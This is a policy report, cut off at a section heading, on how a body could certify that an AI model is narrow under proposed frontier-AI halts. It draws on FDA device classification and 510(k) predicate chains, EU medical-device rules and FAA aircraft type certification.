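# Medical device, aviation and EU notified-body precedents for certifying that an AI model is narrow

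## Narrow-AI exemptions and the basics of conformity assessment

A narrow AI model can do only a limited set of tasks or work in only one domain. The usual examples are programs that predict the shapes of proteins or steer cars. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, do a wide range of things, including many that their developers didn't set out to train them to do. The difference matters for policy because proposals to halt the training of the most advanced ("frontier") models usually exempt narrow ones.

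Someone would then have to decide which models qualify, and would presumably issue a narrowness certificate to those that do. No regulator issues one today, but regulators certify many other products through conformity assessment, which is any use of testing, inspection, audit or document review to show whether a product meets stated requirements. Medical device classification, aircraft type certification and the EU's system of notified bodies have all been in use for decades, and a certifier of AI models could borrow from each.

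### Why a halt needs a line around narrow models

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development in the meantime. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Barrett (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026) reported that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

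Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. (A separate part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.) The maker of a superhuman protein predictor would therefore want to show that the model lacks this breadth now and that nobody could easily add it. The second claim is much harder to support because it concerns what other people could do with the model later.

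### A ceiling on computation, with carve-outs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed and sets out a treaty article by article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk from superintelligent AI. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would run it.

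The treaty sorts training runs by size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Member countries would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, submit the training code and data for review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without asking permission. A separate ban, with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, which means further training of an existing model. It is meant for the 50 to 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, and the drafters saw no way to stop people from using them but thought it feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily.

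For scale, sixteen H100s (Nvidia AI chips) would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Together, the chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set limits by what a model can do, but they chose computation because it is easy to count and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A ceiling on computation, however, stops a run on protein sequences as readily as a run of the same size on general internet text. Article IV(4) therefore lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for driverless cars, medical technology, safety testing and anything else "deemed safe by the Director-General". A carve-out may let a run exceed the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations under the technical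 body's oversight, or it may give a run in the monitored band a presumption of approval. Either of the two lead countries can veto a carve-out. In MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, the clause covers specialised runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes", and another article leaves research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation unrestricted.

The clause names industries but gives no test for whether a model is narrow, and industry is a poor guide to breadth. A program that outlines tumours on a scan is medical technology, but arguably so is a general language model that a hospital has bought to write its discharge letters. The timing is also a problem, because the Director-General would have to grant a carve-out above the ceiling before the training run starts, when, by the drafters' own account, nobody can say what the model will be able to do.

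For monitored runs, the technical body would see all the code and data, could call for copies of the model partway through, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities. Training data is evidence of a model's scope, since a model trained only on protein sequences is unlikely to have learned English. The treaty is also still a draft and, as treaties commonly do, leaves several definitions to later annexes. The technical body would still need to find or develop a test for whether a model is narrow. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is one of the difficulties in verifying compliance.

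### Narrowness as a shelter from liability

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes capping computation at 10²⁷ FLOP for training, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation. Because these caps are high, he relies largely on liability law and risk tiers to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

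Under the liability rule, whoever builds or runs a system that is at once highly general, highly capable and highly autonomous would be liable for any harm it causes, even without proof of fault, and every company in the chain would share responsibility. Developers whose systems qualify for one of several safe harbours would instead face ordinary fault-based liability. The safe harbours cover systems that use little computation, are weak, are passive, or come with a guarantee of safety and control. They also cover narrow systems, which Aguirre defines as having a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which the developer specifically designed and trained them.

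To claim the narrow harbour, a developer prepares a safety case for approval by a government agency or an auditor credentialed by one. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on AI institutions, notes that operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce them. For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants the argument to include numbers. In "Engineering the future", the chapter on controllable AI in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, a guarantee consists of a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that figure.

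Aguirre's definition of a passive system requires it to stay passive "even under modest modification", but his definition of a narrow system has no such phrase. As written, the definition seems to count a model built for one job as narrow even if a buyer could cheaply retrain it for ten others.

The tier table works on three scores, for autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
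|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak on all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong on one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong on two | Registration with the national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong on all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case with guaranteed limits on major harm, plus features such as a permanent off-switch |
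| RT-4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In this scheme, a model has strong generality if it has a wide scope of application, succeeds at tasks it wasn't deliberately trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, counts as strong in intelligence but not in generality. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and dozens of video games without knowing the rules in advance, counts as strong in both, so it falls in at least RT-2.

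MuZero is harder to classify than the table suggests. DeepMind trained it afresh for each game, so a copy that has mastered Go cannot play chess. The learning method is general but each trained network is narrow, so an assessor would need to know which one to assess. A narrow model also does not always belong in a low tier. Aguirre notes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. MIRI's clause conflates narrowness with safety, since the Director-General decides what is safe, and a model can have either property without the other.

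### Who tests, against what, and for how long

Both schemes have the same limit, although one is a treaty that requires permission in advance and the other is mostly domestic law that applies after harm has occurred.

MIRI would have an international official do the testing, and either of two rival governments could overturn that official's decisions. Aguirre would leave testing to an agency or a credentialed auditor, but doesn't say who would pay the auditor or what the credential would require. He also expects consortia of AI companies to work with nonprofits and government agencies to develop the standards that define terms such as "narrow", so the companies that want the exemption would help write its terms.

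The standard itself is even less detailed. "Deemed safe" is a conclusion, and "quite limited" is a matter of degree with no scale. A US agency could not run a certification scheme on either phrase for long. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies setting precise criteria as one of the chief problems for any AI regulator, because US law forbids agencies to act arbitrarily or capriciously. The agency would have to show evidence for its criteria, apply them consistently, and give a reasonable basis for failing a model. A list of examples, with AlphaFold on one side and GPT-4 on the other, settles the easy cases but leaves the agency open to legal challenge on the rest.

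Precision also has a drawback, because it gives applicants a target. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would lift a cap on computation, regardless of what the condition was meant to achieve. He was writing about the end of a halt, but an exemption during one would be worth at least as much to a company.

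Neither MIRI's clause nor Aguirre's safe harbour has an expiry date, yet developers keep altering models after release, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data that usually takes far less computation than the original. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability also falls, threefold every year by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now. Their treaty restricts research on algorithms partly to slow this down, but a judgement that some amount of further training is too small to matter would still become outdated if some of that research continued despite the restrictions.

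### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Other industries have had to answer these questions for products such as kettles and cranes, and have a settled vocabulary for it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards organisations, defines the terms. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how the parts of conformity assessment work together.

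A requirement is a stated need or expectation, and it can describe performance or design. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a performance standard for a water pipe specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, while a design standard specifies the gauge of the copper and the diameter. MIRI's FLOP thresholds are more like design standards, because they are easy to check but only loosely tied to how the finished model behaves. Aguirre's "limited scope of tasks" is a performance standard, but it gives no figure to test against. Requirements must also cover everything relevant to their purpose. A standard meant to prevent electric shock from a coffee pot must cover the heating element as well as the cord, because both can shock people. Similarly, a narrowness test for a driving model would be incomplete if it measured only how well the model drives and not what else it can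 do.

Evidence comes from testing, which measures a characteristic by a set procedure; from inspection, which may rely on professional judgement; or from an audit of records and processes. A reviewer then decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the product meets the requirement. If it does, the result is a formal statement, commonly called a certificate, whose scope specifies which products or characteristics it covers. The glossary defines verification as confirming claims about things that have already happened, and validation as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. A carve-out that the Director-General grants before a training run could rest only on validation, because verification requires a model to examine.

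There are three types of conformity assessment, depending on the assessor's relationship to the product. In first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product and issues a declaration. In second-party assessment, the assessor is a buyer, a user or an organisation that represents users' interests, and ISO/IEC lists regulators among the examples. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the maker and has no user interest in the product. Strictly, only a third party's statement is a "certification", so an aviation authority's type certificate is not one, although aviation uses the term.

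A maker's own declaration of conformity is often enough. Carnahan and Phelps say schemes generally accept one when the consequences of a faulty product are low, the penalties for selling it are suitable, or it can be taken off the market. Narrow AI under a halt fits these conditions badly. Supporters of a halt think a mistake could be catastrophic, and once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, a recall can't retrieve the copies. Penalties would still be available, but it is uncertain how much they would deter. This suggests using an outside assessor, at least for models whose weights might spread.

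Outside assessors also need to be checked. Accreditation is a third party's formal finding that a testing or certifying organisation is competent, impartial and consistent. Designation is a government's decision to let an organisation do specific official assessment work, and governments often ask for accreditation first. The United States has several such arrangements. The Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify radio transmitters, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises and then audits private laboratories that test workplace equipment.

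Surveillance here means repeating some of the checks after the certificate is issued, to make sure that the product still meets the requirements. The private bodies that certify radio transmitters must take samples from the supplier or the marketplace, test them again, and send the commission a report every year. If a product no longer meets the requirements, the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it.

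### Three regimes that already certify products

Medical device regulators sort products by risk before they ask for evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of device in one of three classes, and the class largely determines how much evidence the maker must provide. Classification depends largely on the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states for the device.

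Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs. The Federal Aviation Administration, or its European counterpart, agrees with the manufacturer on a certification basis, the list of rules that the aircraft must meet. The manufacturer demonstrates compliance, and the authority issues a type certificate that includes the aircraft's operating limits. Much of the checking is done by the manufacturer's own employees, whom the authority has authorized to act for it.

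The European Union relies on notified bodies for much of its product assessment. These are organisations, usually private, that member states designate to assess products before sale. They assess medical devices, lifts and many other goods, and the manufacturer pays them. EU law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. No notified body certifies that a model falls outside that definition, and neither the FDA nor any aviation authority certifies that a model is narrow.

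## Medical devices: a class set by the intended purpose

Classifying devices by their makers' stated use suits medicine because the harm from a faulty device depends heavily on what doctors and patients rely on it for. Under a training halt, what a model can do matters regardless of what its maker sells it for, so the medical method would only partly suit a certifier of narrow models.

### What the three US classes require

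Congress created the classes in 1976. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for its reviewers and for industry, describes each class by the controls that would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

Class I devices need only general controls, which apply to every device and require the maker to register with the FDA, list its products, follow good manufacturing practice, keep records and label honestly. Makers can sell most class I devices without prior review. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA sets for a particular type of device. A special control might be a performance standard, a patient registry or monitoring after sale.

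A device belongs in Class III if the FDA lacks the information to write adequate controls for it and the device sustains life, matters greatly to health or may carry an unreasonable risk. Its maker typically needs premarket approval, which requires proving that the device itself is safe and effective.

A new type of device automatically starts in class III, the strictest class. It stays there unless the FDA finds it equivalent to a device in a lower class or reclassifies it. A certifier of AI models could likewise treat every model as general until its developer shows that it is narrow. This would also settle the status of models that nobody has had time to assess.

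### How the FDA establishes the intended use

The federal rule, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. Evidence of that intent can come from labels, advertising, spoken or written statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A 2021 revision added the words "design or composition". According to the law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), the evidence can also include directions to the sales force, internal company documents and claims the company never made public.

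Doctors often use a device for something its label doesn't cover, which is called off-label use. A device does not gain a new intended use just because the company selling it knows about this. But a distributor who sells the device for a different purpose from the manufacturer's has to supply labelling for that purpose. The same device can therefore have one intended use when the manufacturer sells it and another when a distributor does.

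The FDA considers less evidence of intended use when it reviews most new devices. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a device with an older one, the statute requires the agency to base the intended use on the proposed labelling. The FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002) instructs staff to infer it from other evidence only in rare cases.

The agency also distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications, which are the disease and patients it is for. Some devices, such as a scalpel for cutting tissue, have what the FDA calls "tool type" indications, which don't specify a disease. If the maker claims that the scalpel removes a particular kind of cancerous cell, the indication becomes specific and may raise new questions.

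In another of the agency's examples, a company had clearance for a surgical device that ablates (destroys) heart tissue and then sought clearance to market it for treating atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The technology was similar, but the treatment requires an elaborate maze of lesions and carries more risk of heart block. The FDA had already cleared the device's basic function, but it concluded that treating atrial fibrillation was a new intended use that required premarket approval.

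A general language model is a tool in the same sense as a scalpel. Its developer can describe it as an aid to writing or to designing molecules, and each description would suggest different tests. Certification of narrowness would have to produce the same result under both descriptions, because the model is the same.

### Three routes to market

The most common route for AI devices is the 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. At least 90 days before selling a device, the maker submits a comparison with a predicate, a device already legally on the US market. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through the process, found that 84 of the 86 AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026 took this route.

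The maker must show "substantial equivalence", a test with two parts:

1. The new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
2. It has the same technological characteristics. If it differs significantly in materials, design, energy source or other features, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

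The last condition concerns whether the old evidence is still relevant. In the FDA's example, the predicate dissects embryos mechanically and the new device uses a laser. Reviewers have to ask what heat does to the embryo, a question that never came up for the predicate, so the laser fails the test even though both tools have the same purpose. The agency says such failures are rare, and only about a tenth of its refusals to find equivalence are due to a new intended use.

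A maker can't rely on one predicate for its device's intended use and on another, with a different intended use, for its technology. But it can combine features from several predicates. For example, a bedside monitor may measure several vital signs if each measurement has its own predicate and none interferes with the others. Allowing such combinations would be a bad rule for AI models, because a developer could make one broad model by combining twenty tasks, each of which a certifier had accepted in a separate narrow model.

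A device without a suitable predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA assesses the device on its own evidence and creates a new category for it, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others in that category. The two exceptions in Innolitics' count took this route, creating categories for neurological classification and burn-wound assessment. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval.

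### The same skin-lesion classifier in two systems

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation 2017/745, also starts from the intended purpose but has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). The rules in its Annex VIII assign a device to a class, and the strictest applies if several fit. For most devices above class I, a notified body then has to assess the maker's evidence. Rule 11 covers software:

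| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
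| Anything else | I |

Suppose a company trains a network on photographs of moles to tell family doctors how likely a mole is to be melanoma. The output informs a diagnosis, so Rule 11 puts the software in at least class IIa. False reassurance could let a melanoma spread and kill the patient, which points to class III. The company might argue for IIb if it describes the software as helping doctors decide whom to refer for a biopsy. The wording of the intended purpose could therefore change the class.

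In the United States, the company would first look for a predicate. In 2011 the FDA approved MelaFind, an optical scanner for suspected melanoma, through premarket approval as a class III device. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that analyses light scattered by the skin to help primary-care doctors assess suspicious lesions, through De Novo as a class II device. A maker of photographic software could cite DermaSensor as a predicate, but would have to argue that analysing photographs does not raise different questions from analysing scattered light. That argument might fail because of lighting and camera quality, and the software would then need its own De Novo request or premarket approval. The same network could plausibly be class II in the United States and class III in Europe.

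The company could also put the network in an app that only files photographs of moles by date and never displays a melanoma score. With no diagnostic purpose, the app would belong in class I in Europe or fall outside device law altogether. The FDA might cite the app's design as evidence of a hidden purpose, but a score that nobody sees cannot mislead anyone. Medical regulators can reasonably ignore an ability that no one uses, but a narrowness certifier has to account for it because a later owner could turn it on.

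In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including a lower class for some software. A melanoma classifier would probably benefit less than most software, because an error could be fatal. The proposal keeps the intended purpose as the basis for classification. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the proposal before it becomes law.

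### Chains of predicates and their recalls

A cleared device can serve as a predicate for a later one, so comparisons form chains. A device that the FDA clears this year may resemble one from five years ago, which resembled an earlier one, and so on back to a product on sale before May 1976, without anyone necessarily comparing the newest device with the first.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, to examine the system. The institute's committee concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that 510(k) clearance was not a determination that a device was safe and effective. The early devices had never been systematically reviewed for safety and effectiveness, so a new device's similarity to one was weak evidence of either. The committee did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe, but it thought the comparison could not be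 fixed and recommended a new framework. The FDA kept the system. In its 2014 guidance, the agency maintains that safety and effectiveness underlie every comparison. It also says that its reviewers rely in part on an earlier finding about the predicate, which means their conclusions depend partly on how good that finding was.

Metal-on-metal hip implants are the usual cautionary example. *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, cites them as a case in which failing to appreciate the differences between successive devices had disastrous effects on patients.

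Two 2023 studies in *JAMA* looked for a wider pattern. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al.) examined 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. (Recall classes are separate from device classes, and class I is the most serious.) The study could trace predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had relied on a predicate with a class I recall of its own. Predicates with a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched predicates without one to have supported a device that later had a class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

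Everhart and colleagues, in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied a much larger sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% had a class I or II recall by 2020. Devices whose predicates had recalls in progress were more likely to be recalled themselves, by about nine percentage points at the highest level of exposure in the study.

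Neither study proves that the comparison caused the failures. Some types of device may be harder to build than others, and a predicate and its descendants usually belong to the same type. Matching reduces this problem but can't remove it. The studies are still good evidence that a device is more likely to have defects if its predicate did. The law does little to prevent this. A device becomes ineligible as a predicate only if the FDA itself took it off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. Since makers carry out most recalls voluntarily, a recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate.

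A certifier that cleared models because they resembled a certified one would face the same drift, probably faster. If each new model could use 20% more training computation than the one before, the tenth new model would use about six times as much as the original, though no single increase would look alarming. The comparison might also rest on the wrong features. Developers train transformers, the network design behind most language models, on protein sequences as well as text, so two transformers of the same size can have similar designs but almost no abilities in common.

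Resemblance could still help a certifier decide which tests to run. Comparing each new model with a fully tested original, and repeating the full tests after a set number of generations, would be safer. The certifier would also need to record which earlier model each certificate relies on, because if someone discovers that a certified model can do far more than its certificate allows, every certificate that relies on it needs to be reviewed.

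### A narrow device built on a general model

Companies now build medical devices on language models that can also write poems and computer code. The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps patients follow insulin instructions set by their clinicians, on December 23, 2025, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Its maker calls it the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' article *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

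The database lists UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator. The FDA's decision summary names d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system, as the predicate. If UpDoc's claim to be first is right, d-Nav had no patient-facing language model, yet the FDA found the two devices substantially equivalent.

UpDoc's structure helps explain this. Its cloud software has a Conversation Service, which talks to the patient, and a separate Clinical Service. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA-cleared product as conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside. On that reading, the language model does not generate the dose. The resulting product is narrow, but its clearance is not evidence that the model inside it is narrow.

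*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose after fine-tuning. The model learns broad internal representations from its original training, and fine-tuning for one prediction task adapts them without building a new model from scratch. If this is right, a developer could not earn a narrowness certificate just by fine-tuning a large language model to read scans.

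The FDA set out its current thinking in August 2026, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, stresses that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Comments were due by October 19. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes its central choice, which is to evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not "the foundation model standing alone". (A foundation model is a general model on which other companies build products.)

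The paper would grade each function by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics reports that a suggestion of hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the resulting grid and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the paper doesn't explain how the grid relates to classes I, II and III, or which functions count as devices.

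The FDA concedes that its usual method for software, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may not work for generative models, which may have too many of both. It is considering an approach closer to how doctors are licensed, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the models might be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice.

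A licensing exam samples what a doctor can do, but it doesn't establish that the doctor lacks an unrelated ability, such as speaking Portuguese. A narrowness certificate depends on the untested abilities, and a good score on the tested ones is no evidence about them. Wang and colleagues note that evaluators of task-specific systems have a clear target, a bounded range of inputs and results that others can reproduce. Those advantages come from having a defined task, and a search for abilities outside that task has none of them.

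One proposed benchmark comes closer. According to Innolitics, its element S.2, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", would test whether a device stays within its role under adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually drift off the subject. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. This tests confinement, and a certifier could use it for models that the public can reach only through a controlled service. It would not help with a model whose weights are public, because a user could remove the filters and instructions that keep it within bounds.

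The discussion paper also suggests a voluntary file in which the developer of a foundation model would give the FDA confidential information, such as the model's architecture and the origin of its training data. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing it would not authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A body certifying that a model is narrow would want much the same information, but would have to make the file compulsory, because a developer with something to hide would not volunteer it.

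### Where the FDA looks past the maker's statement

The FDA can still act on uses that the maker leaves out of its label. Under section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can require a warning or other limitation in the labelling if there is a reasonable likelihood that people will use the device for a purpose not in the proposed labelling, and if that use could cause harm.

Under the FDA's 2002 procedure, only an Office Director can decide to require labelling limitations, and the director may not delegate that decision. A reviewer who suspects harmful off-label use, perhaps because of the device's design or published literature, first resolves every other problem with the application. The director then consults the company, which can change the design to address the concern. If it does not, the director issues a letter clearing the device only with specified limitations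 in the labelling. The company needs a new clearance to change or remove them, and the same limitations apply to any later device that a company claims is equivalent to this one.

An AI certifier could use several parts of this procedure. The procedure starts from foreseeable behaviour by people other than the maker, gives the maker a reason to redesign, and applies the limitation to later devices in the chain of predicates. For a model, the redesign might mean removing a category of training data or keeping the weights on the developer's own servers.

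The remedy is weaker than the inquiry, because a warning in the documentation of a downloadable model does nothing to stop someone who wants to retrain it, whereas a warning on a device reaches doctors who have professional duties and could face a malpractice suit. The first condition also sets the threshold too low. Curious people try everything, so off-label use of a model is almost certain and the condition would exclude hardly any models. Requiring an identifiable harmful use sets the threshold too high, because an unexpected breadth of ability might matter to a halt before anyone could identify such a use.

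By contrast, the FDA doesn't review every function of a multi-function product in full. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some kinds of software function from the definition of a device. A product can combine these with device functions. Under the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), reviewers assess the device function and consider the others only for their effect on it. For example, the agency doesn't regulate a general-purpose computer, but may consider whether the computer could make a medical app on it less safe. If a product analyses data and displays trends, and only the analysis is under review, the clearance covers only the analysis.

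This makes sense for a phone, since the FDA has no reason to assess its calendar. It doesn't suit a narrowness certifier, whose job is to assess those other functions. A developer with a general model and one medical feature could get the feature cleared without the FDA cataloguing what else the model does.

The engineering advice in the same guidance is more useful. The FDA recommends separating the device function from the rest of the product in its architecture, code and data so that reviewers can assess it independently. It suggests asking whether the functions share code, write to the same memory or depend on each other's results. In a language model, the same weights produce the insulin conversation and everything else, so engineers can't cleanly partition the network itself. They can put a partition around it, as UpDoc seems to have done with its separate clinical service, but this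 confines the product without changing the model's abilities.

### The case for borrowing from the FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made an early and detailed case for FDA-style oversight of AI in *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They wanted developers of foundation models to have to prove their models were safe, regulators to be able to stop a model at approval gates, and oversight to continue after release. They argued partly that a developer knows much more about its product than a regulator does, and that needing approval gives it a reason to hand over the evidence.

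*Safe before sale* appeared three years ago, before the FDA had cleared anything like UpDoc, but its argument about information is just as good today, and it applies especially to narrowness. The developer has the training data, the records of failed experiments and the easiest access for testing. An outsider who wanted to prove the model broad would have to find an ability that the developer may already know about.

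*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving the most capable AI models before sale, describes how the agency got much of its power. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical also used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

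Massengill's laboratory had tested the qualities that its customers would notice. A developer that tests a protein model only on proteins would be making a similar mistake, and requiring approval wouldn't correct it unless the regulator also specified the missing test. In 1938 chemists already knew how to test for toxicity, so Congress could demand the evidence at once. The FDA has not reached that point with generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA's discussion paper proposes ways to measure performance but doesn't explain how makers should set the design requirements that would determine the pass marks.

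## Aircraft: a design tested against agreed rules and operating limits

Aviation has detailed design requirements that testers use to judge whether a design passes. Lenz found no such requirements in the FDA's paper on generative AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settles the aviation requirements with the manufacturer for each new design before anyone tests it.

### One airliner from application to certificate

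Suppose a company is designing a twin-engine airliner with a wing system that automatically reduces gust loads. The company needs a type certificate, which it applies for under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*). It submits a form with a three-view drawing of the aircraft and the basic data it has so far.

The company generally has to meet the rules in force on the day it applies and can ignore later amendments. An application for an airliner is valid for five years, and most others are valid for three. A company that needs longer must apply again or accept the rules in force on a later date, which can be no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate.

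These rules are the core of the certification basis, and many are specific. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for approving frontier AI models, quotes two. A twin-engine airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the takeoff surface. Each emergency light must have enough power for ten minutes after an emergency landing.

If the ordinary rules don't adequately cover the gust system, section 21.16 directs the FAA to write special conditions that provide a level of safety equivalent to those rules. A special condition is a regulation for one particular aircraft design, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?* The FAA's *Special Conditions* notice for the Cessna 525, a small business jet, proposed special conditions for a similar system that another company wanted to add with new winglets. They covered how systems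 and structures interact, because the strength a wing needs depends partly on whether such a system is working.

The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32 special conditions, including one for the stairs between its decks. If the same condition keeps coming up, the FAA can turn it into a general rule. In June 2026, it proposed doing this for several airliner conditions, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*.

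The company then writes a plan of the tests and analyses that will prove each point. *Certified Safe* says FAA staff should be able to tell from the plan that the results would show compliance if everything went well. For common rules, the agency publishes advisory circulars that suggest methods of proof. Aircraft testing starts only after this planning.

The company first checks that the materials, parts and assembly match the drawings, completes the structural and ground tests, and sends the FAA a flight-test report signed by its own pilot. It may not change the aircraft between these checks and the FAA's tests. The flight tests include at least 150 hours of flying to determine whether the equipment is reliable, or 300 if the turbine engines are of a type new to certified aircraft. Flight tests must stop if the company's test pilot is unable or unwilling to fly one of them. The FAA's own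 pilots fly some of the tests, but the agency leaves much of the checking to the company's employees.

Before issuing the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets every applicable rule or makes up for any shortfall in an equally safe way. It must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Under section 21.41, the certificate includes the design, the rules it met and the operating limits on such things as weight, speed and loading. The certificate normally has no expiry date.

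A certifier of narrow AI models could copy the order of these steps. If the certifier and the developer agree beforehand which abilities to test for and what score counts as having one, the developer can't drop a test that went badly and the certifier can't add one to block an unpopular applicant. Special conditions would also be useful for models with unusual features. For example, a protein predictor that accepts written instructions is unusual for its type, so the certifier could require tests of general language ability for that model alone.

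However, the FAA can usually spot a novel feature in an aircraft's drawings, while a developer can give a model a new ability just by changing the training data. The certifier would have to inspect the data as well as the design, and might still miss something. Five years would also be too long to freeze everything, because testers keep finding better ways to bring out what a model can do. The certifier could fix the requirement (for example, no useful ability to write code) on the day of the application, but should test for it with the best methods available when it runs the test.

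### Crop dusters and the restricted category

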